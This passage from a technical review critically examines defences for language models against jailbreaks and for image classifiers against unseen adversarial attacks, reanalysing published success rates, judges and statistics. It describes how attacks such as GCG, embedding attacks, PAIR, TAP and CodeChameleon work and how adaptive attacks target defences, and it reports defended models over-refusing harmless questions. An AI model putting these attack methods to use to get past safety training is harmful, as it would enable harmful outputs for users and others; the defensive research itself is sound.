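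They tested both versions with three attacks on requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful tasks, or *behaviours*, for testing chat models. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) adds a suffix to the prompt and swaps tokens in the suffix to make a harmful answer more likely. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version that takes into account how harmful the model's whole answer is. The embedding attack optimises vectors that are placed after the prompt and need not correspond to any text. They ran each GCG attack once on each of 80 behaviours. They ran the embedding attack six times on each of 41 behaviours, with different learning rates, starting texts and stopping rules, and counted only the most harmful answer for each behaviour.

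Two language models judged the answers. The HarmBench judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, while the StrongREJECT judge gives a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Judge | Circuit breakers | Triplet, no mining | Triplet, mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | StrongREJECT | 29.27% | 12.20% | 4.88% |
| Embedding | HarmBench | 90.24% | 65.85% | 75.61% |
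| REINFORCE-GCG | StrongREJECT | 3.75% | 0% | 2.50% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | HarmBench | 13.75% | 0% | 3.75% |
| GCG | StrongREJECT | 1.43% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | HarmBench | 2.86% | 0% | 0% |

Mining improved one of the six results, made three worse, and left the two GCG results at zero. The improvement was against embedding attacks, which, like the training attack, change the model's internal numbers directly. Mining had no measured benefit against text attacks. With mining, the average StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 0.48 to 6.99 for REINFORCE-GCG and from 0.43 to 1.36 for GCG.

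The paper's introduction highlights reductions in attack success rate from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks, judged by StrongREJECT, and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG, judged by HarmBench. The starting rates are for circuit breakers. The undefended model's rates are 90% and 53% by the same judges. The 5% and 0% results come from different versions of the method. With mining, the rates are 5% for embedding attacks and 4% for REINFORCE-GCG, and without it they are 12% and 0%.

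Mining had little effect on general ability. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 74.30% without mining and 74.91% with it. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the score was 63.85% without mining and 63.38% with it. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Why the two judges disagree

Out of 41 behaviours, the HarmBench judge counts 27 successful embedding attacks without mining and 31 with it, while StrongREJECT counts 5 without mining and 2 with it. So for at least 22 behaviours without mining and at least 29 with it, HarmBench counts a success and StrongREJECT does not.

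Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the HarmBench judge's tendency to score an answer by its opening, even when the rest is nonsense. This is plausible, because models with defences of this kind often start an answer and then produce nonsense. If they are right, the mined model starts harmful answers more often but completes fewer of them. The StrongREJECT result would then be more relevant to someone trying to get working instructions.

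Still, this does not settle which judge is right about these answers. StrongREJECT could miss harmful content in a damaged answer, and for some requests a few harmful sentences are enough to make the answer harmful. If HarmBench's verdicts depend mostly on how an answer opens, they are also less informative about REINFORCE-GCG, where they supply the other headline figure. Having people read the 82 answers from the two models would take little effort and would be better than choosing between the judges after seeing the results.

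### How much 41 and 80 behaviours can show

The differences between the two versions rest on very few answers. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both models were equally vulnerable:

| Comparison | Without mining | With mining | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, StrongREJECT | 5 of 41 | 2 of 41 | 0.43 |
| Embedding, HarmBench | 27 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 0.47 |
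| REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench | 0 of 80 | 3 of 80 | 0.25 |

None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the apparent benefit against embedding attacks and the apparent harm against REINFORCE-GCG could both easily be due to chance.

Fisher's test treats the two groups of behaviours as independent, but both models faced the same ones, so a paired test would suit the design better. A paired test uses only the behaviours on which the models differ. For the embedding attacks, the result most favours mining if the other model also failed on both behaviours where the mined model failed. The models would then differ on three behaviours, all in mining's favour, and the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. If the failures did not overlap at all, it would be 0.45. In the REINFORCE-GCG result, the models also differ on three behaviours, all in one direction, so the p-value is again 0.25. Even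 when all the differences are in the same direction, a paired test needs at least six of them to give a p-value below 0.05.

These p-values do not show that mining has no effect. If the true success rates were 12.2% and 4.9%, an unpaired test would need roughly 225 behaviours per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simko and colleagues say they limited REINFORCE-GCG to 80 behaviours because each attack took two hours on a GPU. They would also have to train each version several times to measure the variation between training runs, which testing more behaviours would not capture.

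By the StrongREJECT judge, the whole advantage of mining against the embedding attack depends on one of the six attack configurations. The version without mining failed on four behaviours under that configuration and on two under another, with one behaviour in common. The mined version failed on two behaviours, both under a third configuration. If the configuration with four failures were left out, each version would have two failures.

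The published GCG success rates for the defended models also don't match the stated 80 behaviours. Rates such as 1.43% and 2.86% correspond to 1 and 2 out of 70, but not to any whole number out of 80. The undefended model's rates do fit 80. Both triplet versions have a rate of zero, so the mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it is unclear how many tests those zeros are based on.

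The other inconsistency is in the summary of the six embedding configurations. The main text and the appendix give the same numbers, but the headings for the StrongREJECT success rate and the average StrongREJECT score are swapped between them. The detailed results agree with the appendix, which gives average success rates of 2.44% without mining and 0.49% with it. However, the appendix summary gives the mined version's highest success rate for any configuration as 2.44%, while the detailed results give 5%, a difference of one behaviour. Only the 5% figure fits the overall result of two failures.

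### Altered formats, other languages and Mistral

The test with random capital letters and translations covers 159 behaviours. For each altered text, Simko and colleagues measured how far the defence moved the hidden states, then divided this by how far it moved those of the original text. They kept the lowest ratio for each behaviour and averaged over behaviours and layers. A result near 1 means the hidden states of even the least affected version moved, on average, about as far as those of the original.

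With cosine distance, mining improved the ratio slightly, from 0.66 to 0.70. With Euclidean distance, the ratio was 0.80 with or without mining.

The results for each kind of alteration look different. With cosine distance, mining lowered the ratio in all five languages, for example from 1.00 to 0.88 in German and from 0.91 to 0.85 in Ukrainian. It raised the ratio slightly for random capitals, from 0.83 to 0.84. Both findings can be true if mining makes the ratios more even. Suppose two altered versions of a text have ratios of 0.6 and 1.0 without mining, and 0.7 and 0.8 with it. The lowest ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while the average falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

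The ratio also doesn't directly measure robustness, because the test involves no attacker and doesn't check whether the model gives a harmful answer. A defence that moved every text by the same tiny amount would score a perfect 1, but it might not protect against any attacks.

The published results for Mistral 7B include no version trained with mining, so they don't help settle whether mining works. Under the StrongREJECT judge, embedding attacks had a success rate of 92.68% against the original model, 41.46% against circuit breakers and 34.15% against the triplet defence. Under the HarmBench judge, the triplet defence did worse than circuit breakers, with a success rate of 97.56% compared with 85.37%. Simko and colleagues used the settings chosen for Llama 3 8B and suggest that other models may need their own tuning.

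Another ablation on Llama 3 8B helps judge the size of the mining effect. Removing the term that pushes benign states away from harmful ones lowered the success rate of embedding attacks, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge, from 12.20% to 7.32%, or from five behaviours to three. Mining lowered it from five to two by the same judge. Either the separating term, one of the main ideas behind the triplet defence, weakens the defence against these attacks, or changes of two or three behaviours are mostly noise. Simko and colleagues did not train a version with mining but without that term, which could have shown whether mining depends on it.

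### Related comparisons from 2026

*LocalAlign* (2026), which defends language models against prompt injection, reports a much larger effect from a related kind of training example. It uses a language model to write examples whose wrong answers are close to the correct one. Replacing these examples with standard training data raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent, a test of models that use tools, from 0.0% to 21.5%.

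This supports the idea that difficult examples teach a model more than easy ones. But the examples come from a prompt rather than an optimised attack on the model being trained, so they are not strictly adversarial hard negatives. Replacing the whole set also changes the examples' source and content as well as their difficulty. A cleaner control would use examples from the same generator with wrong answers that are farther from the correct one.

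The result of an on-off comparison can also depend on which attack the researchers test. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) varies the strength of adversarial training in models that score texts, such as search rerankers and the reward models used to train chatbots. Stronger training against small changes to words or embeddings often had a weak, mixed or harmful effect on resistance to injected content. Training on injected content improved that resistance most clearly. In reward models, it also improved resistance to attacks that swap or alter words, and did so more than PGD training.

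## Image models tested on attacks left out of training

To measure protection against unseen attacks, researchers train a network against one kind of attack and test it against others. Its accuracy under a new attack means little without comparison to other networks. Suppose a contrastive defence keeps 50% accuracy under adversarial fog, while an undefended network keeps 20%. If ordinary adversarial training with the same training attack keeps 48%, the contrastive part of the defence explains only 2 of the 30 points. A third comparison, with a network trained directly on fog, shows how much protection was possible. If that network keeps 85%, the contrastive defence's protection transferred only partly to fog.

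Published tests rarely compare a contrastive defence with both a supervised baseline and a network trained directly on the test attacks. The evaluation of the best-known contrastive defence includes a supervised baseline but no directly trained network, and the broadest early benchmark includes directly trained networks but no contrastive ones.

### RoCL under larger budgets and other distance measures

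In June 2020, Kim and colleagues tested RoCL, which trains without labels and uses attacked images as positives. The training attack could change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. Each test attack limited either the change to each value, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the sum of the absolute changes. With a sum limit of 12, an attacker could switch 12 of the image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1, or shift all of them by about 1/255.

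The baselines were ordinary supervised adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Both trained against the same limit as RoCL. For RoCL, Kim and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear classifier on top, either on clean images or on attacked ones. The results for ResNet-18, a small image network, were:

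| Test | What is new | Supervised | TRADES | RoCL | RoCL, classifier trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | No attack | 81.63% | 77.03% | 83.71% | 80.43% |
| Each value, 8/255 | Nothing | 44.50% | 48.01% | 40.27% | 47.69% |
| Each value, 16/255 | Larger budget | 14.47% | 22.55% | 9.55% | 15.53% |
| Euclidean length, 0.25 | Distance measure | 72.26% | 68.07% | 66.39% | 68.30% |
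| Euclidean length, 0.5 | Distance measure | 59.26% | 57.93% | 63.82% | 66.19% |
| Sum, 7.84 | Distance measure | 66.74% | 62.93% | 79.21% | 77.31% |
| Sum, 12 | Distance measure | 55.74% | 53.79% | 76.17% | 75.05% |

When the classifier is trained on clean images, RoCL does worse than both baselines under the larger budget and the smaller Euclidean limit. It beats supervised training by 4.6 points at the larger Euclidean limit, and by 12.5 and 20.4 points under the two sum limits. Kim and colleagues state that RoCL is more robust to unseen attacks except for small changes under the sum limit, but in their results the exception is small changes under the Euclidean limit. The same pattern appears on a larger network and on CIFAR-100.

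The scores under the sum limits are probably too high. Every change with a Euclidean length of up to 12/√3072, or about 0.217, also falls within the sum limit of 12, so RoCL's true accuracy under that limit cannot exceed its accuracy at a length of 0.217. If 76.17% is right for the sum limit, RoCL's accuracy falls by at most 7.5 points as the length rises from 0 to 0.217, by at least 9.8 points from 0.217 to 0.25, and by about 2.6 points from 0.25 to 0.5. Such a steep drop over so short an interval would be very odd, so the attack more likely missed damaging changes that the sum limit allowed. The same check reveals no problem for the supervised network, whose accuracy of 55.74% under the sum limit is well below its 72.26% at a length of 0.25.

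This kind of attack is known to be difficult to run well. PGD has to move each change back inside its limit after every step. Kang and colleagues note that this is hard for the sum limit, so earlier attacks relied on heuristics. Kang's team instead used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which avoids the problem by optimising a linear approximation of the loss inside the limit at each step.

The Euclidean results also need checking. Doubling the permitted length of the perturbation lowers the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points but RoCL's by only 2.6. RoCL may really be that insensitive to larger changes, but an attack that stops making progress would produce the same numbers. Until someone retests RoCL with stronger attacks, its large lead on unseen distance measures has been shown only for the attacks that Kim and colleagues ran.

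The remaining tests are milder. Training used 7 PGD steps, and raising the test attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered RoCL's accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%. This small drop makes it less likely that the type of attack used in training failed to converge during testing, but it doesn't show whether attacks using the other distance measures converged.

They also tested attacks made on a different network. On images altered to fool the supervised network, RoCL scored 66.76% and TRADES 60.73%. But RoCL also had higher clean accuracy. RoCL kept about 80% of its correct answers and TRADES about 79%, so they were almost equally robust. On images altered to fool the TRADES network, RoCL scored 77.33% and the supervised network 77.48%.

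RoCL scored 77.35% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 40.27% under PGD. The Carlini–Wagner score is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues don't report the largest change to an image that counted as a successful attack. They also don't give a score for a supervised baseline.

### What contrastive training adds

Contrastive training without attacks gives almost no protection against the attack in the first test. A network trained with SimCLR, the standard contrastive method on which RoCL builds, had an accuracy of 0.63% at 8/255 per value. On the unseen distance measures, SimCLR did better than ordinary supervised training under the sum limit of 12 (25.76% against 15.56%) but worse at a Euclidean length of 0.5 (2.08% against 12.96%). The contrastive loss might therefore help somewhat under the sum limits, but attacking images during training has a far larger effect.

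Other comparisons had similar results. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained networks using a contrastive loss without labels, a contrastive loss with labels, and ordinary supervised learning. When the networks had no adversarial training, the one trained without labels was the least robust to PGD. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) also reports evidence that contrastive self-supervision does not by itself make networks robust.

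Ghofrani and colleagues then measured the similarity between representations of clean and attacked images at every layer. In networks trained without attacks, these representations differed considerably. After adversarial training they became very similar, whichever of the three losses the network had used. Greater similarity was associated with greater robustness, especially near the end of the network. This similarity is closely related to the feature variation discussed in the theory section, and the results suggest that adversarial training lowers that variation without needing any particular contrastive loss. However, the main tests use PGD, the type of attack used in training, so they cannot establish whether the three losses also give equal protection against new attacks.

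The contrastive loss can still be useful as a starting point. In the same experiments, the best results came from adversarial contrastive training followed by adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network with labels. The extra fine-tuning made little difference to networks trained with labels from the start. The benefit may come from training in two stages and adding labels late, rather than from how the contrastive loss treats negatives.

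False negatives in the contrastive loss also matter. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* adds a way of handling them to RoCL, which Qi and Shah classify as false-negative removal. The modified method gave consistent gains over RoCL, averaged over five training runs and again measured after adversarial training with PGD and the usual limit on each value.

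RoCL's result could also come from its random cropping and recolouring of images or from its longer training. Kim and colleagues retrained TRADES with the same image alterations, and its accuracy under the sum limit of 12 rose only from 53.79% to 55.95%, so the alterations alone do not explain RoCL's 76.17%. RoCL trained for 1,000 passes through the data, while Kang and colleagues, for example, used 200 for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

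The results are harder to interpret when RoCL is fine-tuned with labels and attacked images. Under the sum limit of 12, the fine-tuned network scored 56.07% with ResNet-18, about the same as supervised training alone, but 79.22% with the larger ResNet-50. Fine-tuning with TRADES gave 58.04% with ResNet-18 and 53.54% with ResNet-50. Adding a contrastive term to the supervised fine-tuning reversed the order of the two networks, with 81.18% for ResNet-18 and 64.56% for ResNet-50. A real property of the representation would be unlikely to appear and disappear like this. The jumps could come from an attack that works well on some networks and poorly on others, or from differences between single training runs.

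None of RoCL's advantage can be confidently attributed to adversarial hard negatives, because its attacked images are positives and anchors, and no version of the experiment changes only the negatives. Yu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of negatives in their CIFAR-100 ablation. Giving more weight to close negatives, many of them attacked, added about 3 points under an unseen attack on the colour channels. This gain is much smaller than the 20 points reported for RoCL, but the comparison is better controlled.

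### From one kind of change to another

The distance measures in RoCL's tests all limit how much an attack can change pixels. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied more varied attacks, using networks trained on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. It used five kinds of attack: the three pixel limits, elastic warping, and a JPEG attack, which changes the frequency coefficients of a compressed image. Every trained network was tested against 32 attacks, with six or seven sizes of each kind. Each attack tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

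Robustness to warping transferred poorly. Increasing the warping allowed in training beyond a moderate size generally improved resistance to strong warping but lowered accuracy against all other kinds of attack. Training against attacks with a Euclidean limit worked better. Compared with training against attacks with a limit on each value, it gave slightly lower accuracy under that kind of attack and higher accuracy under all others.

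Kang and colleagues tested a wide range of attack sizes, so these findings don't depend on one convenient choice of strength. They also showed how the choice of sizes can mislead by deliberately picking unequal ranges, which made the sum-limited and warping attacks look stronger than they were. They were not confident that their optimiser had fully solved the warping problem, even with three times as many training steps as for the other attacks.

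Later in 2019 they extended this work into ImageNet-UA, the benchmark with adversarial fog and snow. It has six test attacks that nobody is supposed to train on: fog, snow, warping, JPEG, the sum limit, and Gabor noise, which covers parts of the image with a striped texture. All but the sum limit are new kinds of change for a network trained on ordinary pixel attacks. The score against an attack $A$ is

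$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)$ is the accuracy of the tested model $M$ under the attack at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieved. For example, if a model's six accuracies add up to 240 percentage points and those of the directly trained networks add up to 400, the score is 60. The overall score is the average over the six attacks. It includes a comparison with directly trained networks, which RoCL's tests lack.

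| Training attack and limit | Clean accuracy | Score, limit on each value | Score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Each value, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Each value, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Each value, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Euclidean, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| Each value, 16, and Euclidean, 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

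The limits in the table use pixel values from 0 to 255. Adversarial training transfers to new attacks, since even the worst of these choices more than doubles the undefended network's score. But training too hard against one attack can undo part of that benefit. Raising the limit on each value from 4 to 16 improves robustness to that attack by 17 points but lowers the score on unseen attacks by almost 5, so testing only on the training attack would favor the model that does worse on unseen ones.

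The choice of attack also mattered more than the number of attacks. Euclidean training reached 50.7 and gave large gains against warping, snow and Gabor noise, but not against fog. Training on both pixel attacks took twice as much computation and raised the best score by only 0.2. Kang and colleagues also combined the limit on each value with either the sum limit or warping. In both cases, the model resisted the second attack less well than a model trained on that attack alone.

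A score of 50.7 is still well below that of the best directly trained network, which scored above 80 against each attack and often above 90. Because the score is an average, it also does not reflect the model's failure against fog, so it is of little use to someone who expects fog.

Some networks gained protection without seeing any attacks in training. AugMix, a method that randomly mixes altered copies of each training image, raised the overall score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its clean accuracy. It improved five of the six scores but left the JPEG score at 1.8. A similar network trained on about a billion images scored 5.6 points higher than the version trained without them. These networks had trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. The AugMix result is a good reason to include a control with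 random changes whenever a hard-negative method seems to protect against unseen attacks.

### New goals in metric learning

A face recogniser or image search system may also face an attacker who makes the kinds of pixel changes seen in training but has a new goal. Panum and colleagues trained embeddings on adversarial positives, using an attack that raises the triplet loss. They tested the embeddings against an attack with a related but different goal, making the nearest reference image belong to the wrong class. The reference images were also not part of the training data.

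On SOP, a dataset of product photographs, Panum and colleagues' model found a correct nearest neighbour 53.6% of the time when the attack could change each value by up to 0.01. The strongest undefended model scored 71.8% on clean images. Panum and colleagues also attacked models from an earlier attempt at robust metric learning and found them less robust than their developers had reported. The earlier training did not account for how a metric loss depends on the other images in the batch.

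Zhou and Patel's robustness score combines ten attacks on the embedding, so it covers more attack goals. Training on their triplets with limited hardness raised the score on the bird photographs more than fivefold, which is among the better evidence that training on attacked triplets protects against goals outside the training loss. But their attack alters all three images in a triplet, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the negatives. Their collapsed network also scored high, which is a reason not to rely on the total alone.

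All ten attacks change pixels, so a high score means protection against several kinds of pixel noise. Protection against warping or fog would need separate tests.

### Training on several attacks in 2025

More recent work on supervised image classifiers tries to train against several attacks without losing too much on any of them. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train separate copies of a network, each on one task, such as clean images or one type of attack. A global copy keeps a running average of their weights:

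$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001 \sum_a \gamma_a\,\theta_a$$

Here $\theta_g$ denotes the weights of the global copy, $\theta_a$ denotes those of the copy trained on task $a$, and the shares $\gamma_a$ add up to one. After 75 passes through the data, the method starts copying the global weights back into the separate copies every five passes. The aim is to let each copy specialise before its knowledge is combined with the others'. The finished model is the same size as an ordinary one.

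Wang and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attack used in training. Their results allow a comparison between models that had trained on Euclidean attacks and models that had not. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network a ResNet-50:

| Training | CIFAR-10, each value | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | ImageNet, each value | ImageNet, Euclidean |
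|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 44.37% | 56.99% | 34.96% | 57.30% |
| Generalist, clean images and limit on each value | 46.07% | 58.11% | 35.88% | 58.66% |
| Generalist, both attacks | 46.24% | 65.09% | 35.86% | 58.98% |

Training leaves out the Euclidean attack in the first two rows and includes it in the third. Including it raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under that attack by 7 points over the second row. The difference is 9 points on a larger CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet it is only 0.3 points, which might look like nearly complete transfer between the attacks.

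A simpler explanation is that the ImageNet attack hardly differed from the one used in training. The Euclidean limit was 128/255 on CIFAR-10 and 64/255 on ImageNet, while the training limits on each value were 8/255 and 4/255. The Euclidean limit is 16 times the training limit on both datasets, so a Euclidean change spread evenly over at least 16², or 256, values stays within the training limit. That is about 8% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.2% of those in an ImageNet image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels. An ImageNet attack therefore exceeds the training limit only if it concentrates the change on a tiny part of the picture. The attack was also mild, since it lowered the accuracy of a model with ordinary adversarial training by less than 7 points from 64.02% on clean images.

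The main measure that Wang and colleagues report in *Generalist++*, called union robustness, is the average of a model's accuracies under two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh instead let the attacker choose the more damaging attack for each image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average is 55.67% for Wang and colleagues' method trained on both attacks and 51.95% for an earlier method, listed as RMC. But accuracy when the attacker can choose cannot exceed the lower of the two separate accuracies, which is 46.24% for the newer method and 48.32% for RMC. RMC might therefore be the better defence against an attacker who can use either attack.

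Wang and colleagues tested their models on unseen perturbations using natural corruptions such as blur and changes in brightness. The version trained on clean images and both attacks reached 77.76% on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, compared with 75.20% for ordinary adversarial training. Some methods designed to resist several attacks did far worse, including RMC at 53.94% and MSD at 45.79%.

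Those low scores may partly reflect a testing error. On a second set of corruptions, MSD scored 48.03% with one network and 85.75% with the other, while most methods differed by only a few points between the two. The gap could come from a mistake in preparing the images for one of the tests, or from a real but unexplained difference in training.

These corruptions differ from attacks because nobody optimises them against the network. In ImageNet-UA, random fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, but optimised versions produced confident errors. Kang and colleagues found that light snowflakes placed by an optimiser did more damage than heavy random snowfall. The 2.6-point gain in *Generalist++* is useful for a camera in bad weather, but it is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can optimise the placement of snow.

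## Language models and attack filters tested on attacks left out of training

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states, so any text jailbreak is a different kind of attack from the one used in training, even when both are meant to produce the same harmful answer.

Most tests of this kind use the same few families of jailbreak. GCG adds a string of optimised tokens to the request. AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and FewShot put the request inside a long template. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword the request repeatedly, based on the target model's answers. Multilingual attacks translate the request, and CodeChameleon rewrites it as a programming task.

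### Latent adversarial training on new prompt attacks

Latent adversarial training dates from 2024. Researchers with newer defences now use its targeted version, by Sheshadri and colleagues, as a baseline, so the 2026 figures for it come from people with a rival method to present. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, ran it on three models and six attack families (GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and FewShot):

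| Model | Harm score, undefended | Harm score, latent training | Over-refusal, undefended | Over-refusal, latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.93 | 5.05 | 7.4% | 38.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.72 | 6.70 | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.27 | 5.82 | 4.6% | 28.3% |

The harm score is the average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 100. A score of 5 could mean that one answer in twenty was fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful, so the harm score is not a success rate. Over-refusal is the share of questions that the model refuses in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

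Latent adversarial training lowers the harm score by two thirds on Llama and by almost nine tenths on Mistral, so protection against attacks on hidden states carries over to attacks through prompts. But the trained models also refuse about a third of the harmless questions. Some of the improvement may come only from refusing more often, since a model that refuses more of everything will do better on jailbreaks. This problem is worse with the circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues, which have harm scores between 3.85 and 5.70 but make Mistral refuse 83.3% of the harmless questions.

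### The criticism that training attacks are too narrow

Later in 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues, largely the same group, argued in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that the hidden-state attacks used in training cover too narrow a range of behaviour. They point out that the targeted version pushes the model towards one fixed harmful answer for each request. Another version makes the model comply by removing the direction in the hidden states that leads to refusal. Real jailbreaks also produce role-play scenes, hypothetical cases, computer programs and answers in other languages. A model might learn to refuse when it starts to give a direct answer, but still give the same content as code.

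Their remedy uses no target answer. The attack starts from 64 random directions $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$, each of length 1. It adds one direction at a time to the hidden state at layer 10 and measures how the state at layer 20 changes, averaged over $N = 8$ harmful requests:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{20}(x_i; v_k) - h_{20}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h_{20}(x_i)$ is the layer-20 state for request $x_i$, and $h_{20}(x_i; v_k)$ is the same state when $v_k$, scaled to a chosen strength, is added at an earlier layer. The attack then adjusts the directions to maximise the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix with columns $c_1, \dots, c_{64}$.

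To see why this encourages variety, suppose there are two directions and each produces an average shift of length 1. If both shifts point the same way, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the norm is about 1.41. If the shifts are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. Averaging over requests also cancels shifts that point different ways for different requests, so the attack favours directions with a consistent effect.

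This objective does not measure harm, but when the model would otherwise refuse, a large shift often means that it complies. In one run, the share of harmful answers rose from 17% with the random directions to 62–72% from the second step on. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to keep its original next-token probabilities on harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues trained on plain harmful requests and tested on seven attack families: five of the previous six (all but PAIR), plus translation and CodeChameleon. The table's "six families" column averages the harm scores for all of these except CodeChameleon.

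| Model | Defence | Six families | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 14.6 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| | Targeted latent training | 4.5 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| | Target-free | 3.5 | 8.32 | 19.52% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 55.0 | 25.87 | 1.21% |
| | Targeted latent training | 11.1 | 22.81 | 4.67% |
| | Target-free | 4.7 | 8.88 | 4.15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 30.5 | 23.34 | 5.58% |
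| | Targeted latent training | 8.6 | 19.87 | 21.51% |
| | Target-free | 3.7 | 6.33 | 12.48% |

The CodeChameleon results support the criticism most strongly. Targeted latent training lowers the CodeChameleon score by only about 3 points on each model, although it cuts the score for translated requests by more than half. The target-free version does far better on CodeChameleon, which accounts for about two thirds of its total advantage over the targeted version on Llama. On FewShot attacks against Llama, the target-free version does slightly worse (7.48 versus 6.75).

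It is less clear that variety is the reason. Chen and colleagues group the answers to each request by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. Among harmful answers, the entropy rises from 0.07 to 0.70 over the run. If the logarithm is natural, two equally common groups would give 0.69. So the 64 directions seem to produce, on average, the equivalent of about two kinds of harmful answer per request, well short of the full range of real jailbreaks.

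They also compared different sets of directions on Qwen. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 protected the model as well as training on all 512, and better than training on a single targeted direction. They call this causal evidence that coverage matters more than the number of directions. But the comparison lacks a control with 64 random directions or 64 similar ones. Their tests of other settings show little gain beyond 64 directions, so any 64 might have worked as well.

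The two papers also report different results for the baseline. On Mistral, over-refusal after targeted latent training is 32.3% in the earlier paper and 4.67% in the later one. The harm score under TAP is 8.27 in the earlier paper and 19.27 in the later one, although the undefended score is 65.49 in both. Neither paper explains the change. Since the same group's results for one defence vary this much, a difference of a few points between two defences means little.

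### Simulated jailbroken states and an adaptive attack

*Steering Beyond the Support* begins by testing AlphaSteer, an earlier defence, on attack families left out of its training. AlphaSteer learns from examples of jailbreaks how to correct hidden states while the model runs. Chen and colleagues trained it for Mistral on GCG prompts alone. The average harm score on the other five families was 32.3, compared with 59.0 for the undefended model and 5.4 for AlphaSteer trained on all six. They describe this as a failure to generalise, which is a little harsh, since training on GCG alone reduced the score by half as much as training on all six families. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz prompts lowered the score on PAIR only from 38.5 to 35.7.

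Their own method uses no jailbreak examples. A small network gives every hidden state $h$ a number $f(h)$, and training makes this number higher for states that lead to refusal than for other states. While the model runs, the defence repeatedly moves the state uphill:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla f(h)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Training also pushes the gradient towards zero around harmless states, so that ordinary conversations stay as they are.

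The method simulates jailbroken states by adding directions to the states of plain harmful requests. It uses directions that have large, consistent effects at a later layer, and favours those that lead to states where the gradient of $f$ is small, because the current defence would barely correct those states. Training then strengthens the gradient there. This is close to adversarial hard-negative mining because it searches for the examples that the current defence handles worst, although the loss has no anchors or positives.

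The average harm scores over the six families are 4.01 on Llama, 5.26 on Mistral and 4.46 on Qwen, each a little over a point lower than after latent adversarial training. The Mistral score is also slightly below the 5.86 for AlphaSteer trained on all six families. Over-refusal is 16.6%, 20.7% and 23.3% respectively, which is lower than with latent adversarial training but two to twelve times the undefended rates. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as attack success rates "mostly below 5%", but the numbers are harm scores, and 10 of the 18 are below 5.

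They also switched off the adversarial search on Llama, so the method still added directions to the hidden states but no longer searched for ones that were hard to correct. The harm score fell more slowly and levelled off at a worse value. This is more direct evidence that hard examples help than most of the comparisons above, because both versions train on altered states. But it comes only from Llama, which had the least room for improvement.

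Most of these tests use attacks that take no account of the defence. For Mistral, Chen and colleagues also ran GCG against the defended model, once in its usual form and once with an extra term that looks for suffixes the defence would hardly correct:

| Setting on Mistral 7B | Harm score | Final loss of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 63.34 | 0.33 |
| Defended, ordinary GCG prompts | 7.10 | – |
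| Defended, adaptive GCG | 12.55 | 0.96 |
| Defended, adaptive GCG with the extra term | 15.54 | 0.82 |

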